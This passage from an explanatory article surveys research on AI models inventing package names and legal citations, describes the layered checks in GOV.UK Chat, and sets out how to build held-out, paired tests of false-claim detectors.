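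The registry also can't show that a package is safe, because anyone can add one, including an attacker with malware. Ranum's allowlist contained only the 30 programs he had chosen himself. Of 2,282 package names that the five models had invented, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

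A blocklist of the 104 names that all five models invented would have caught 42% of the invented references in Churilov's test (2,699 of 6,363). It would probably catch a smaller share on new prompts, because the names came from the same test. But the test shows that models can repeat some inventions often enough to make listing them worthwhile, unlike the wrong county in *Loveless v. Diehl*.

### Real cases with false descriptions

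Court citations suit an allowlist for the same reason package names do, but the available collections are less complete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were to non-existent cases or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

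The researchers then tested whether models with search tools could find planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. The excerpts also contained 132 genuine citations that weren't in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, while GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, partly because it confirmed others through web searches and other sources. When a case is missing from a collection, a system should therefore look further before calling it invented.

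A citation can also misdescribe a real case. In one filing, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision, for a point about defamation that the decision didn't contain. Checking whether the case exists would not catch this error. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misdescribed cases, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, but only 40.8% of its flags on the whole test were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer of the errors, 62.8% compared with GPT-5's 84.4%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

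In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, each with a one-line description that the decision supported, contradicted or didn't address. The best models were up to 97% accurate. They had more trouble with descriptions the decision didn't address than with ones it contradicted, because a model can find a contradiction in the text but has to check the whole decision to be sure that something is missing.

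Automatic checks on numbers can also miss false statements. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a financial assistant whose code rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in the assistant's notes. The code doesn't check that a note is about the right company, so a draft could still attribute a real profit figure to the wrong one.

### A layered system in use

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, combines several of these layers. According to two accounts by its developer, the Government Digital Service (GDS), GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a question goes through these steps:

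1. Hand-written patterns look for personal data such as email addresses and card numbers. If they find any, the system rejects the question.
2. A language model sorts questions by type, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. Another check blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search retrieves relevant passages from about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages. GDS has removed pages likely to contain personal data.
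4. Anthropic's Claude writes an answer from those passages and cites them. If the guidance is incomplete, it can give a partial answer or none.
5. A language model checks the answer against a set of rules.
6. The user receives links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

This system uses pattern lists for things with a fixed form and takes its facts from an allowlist of pages. It doesn't appear to have a catalogue of false claims. GDS rules out fixes aimed at specific queries because the site covers too many subjects, and says every improvement must generalise. That makes sense for a service with an official source for most of its answers. A chatbot that discusses war rumours has no such source and may need a catalogue of false claims.

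The final check seems to screen for inappropriate content more than for false statements. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, gives personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric as examples of what the check looks for. GDS measures factual accuracy separately, through tests and expert reviews. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and checked the answers, so both steps could have missed the same problems.

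Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope and an average response time of 10.7 seconds. Neither figure measures how many errors each layer catches.

People reviewing flagged answers also miss errors. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a reviewer caught every invented identity but overlooked plausible additions and missing qualifications about half the time. Of 58 documents that contained a fabrication before the review, 44 still had one afterwards. Showing reviewers each claim beside its source might help them catch these subtler errors.

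### Using a catalogue to test generalization

A catalogue can also show whether the learned layers do more than memorise it. The developer sets aside some entries, removes them from both the blocklist and the training data, and tests the system on them. Choosing entries at random isn't enough, because the training data may contain other versions of the same claims. The developer should run a claim matcher first, to keep all versions of a claim together, and then set aside whole groups:

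| Set aside | What it tests | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| A whole subject, such as health | Whether the detector works on unfamiliar subjects | Health claims filed under politics |
| Claims after a certain date | Whether it works on new events | A model that has already read the fact-checks |
| A whole language | Whether it works in an unfamiliar language | Translations of claims used in training |

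Each false claim also needs a matching true one, so that a system can't succeed by rejecting everything. For example, the developer could pair the false height for Mount Everest with the correct one. Demir and Canbaz made false descriptions from true ones by swapping names, reversing outcomes or changing conditions, such as replacing "admissible if" with "admissible regardless of". Both groups need some denials, because if the true claims were all denials of myths, a detector could do well just by looking for the word "not".

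The developer can then count a pair as correct only if the system flags the false claim and passes the true one. Suppose a system flags 76% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If its errors on the two claims are independent, it gets 0.76 × 0.90 = 68% of pairs right. A system that flags 76% of false claims and 60% of true ones gets 30%, barely better than the 25% it would get by flagging half of all claims at random. With 200 pairs, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

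The test should compare the list alone, the detector alone, and the two together against the original model. Some of the test claims also need to stay private. Churilov reused programming questions that had been public since January 2025 and warns that the newer models may have trained on them, which would make those models' error rates look too low.

The developer should then put the missing entries back into the blocklist and run the test again. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that researchers often consider it cheating to use existing fact-checks, because none may exist when a claim first appears. But misleading claims often recur, so old fact-checks work very well in practice. The score without the entries estimates how well the system protects users before anyone has checked a claim, and the score with them estimates how well it protects users afterwards.
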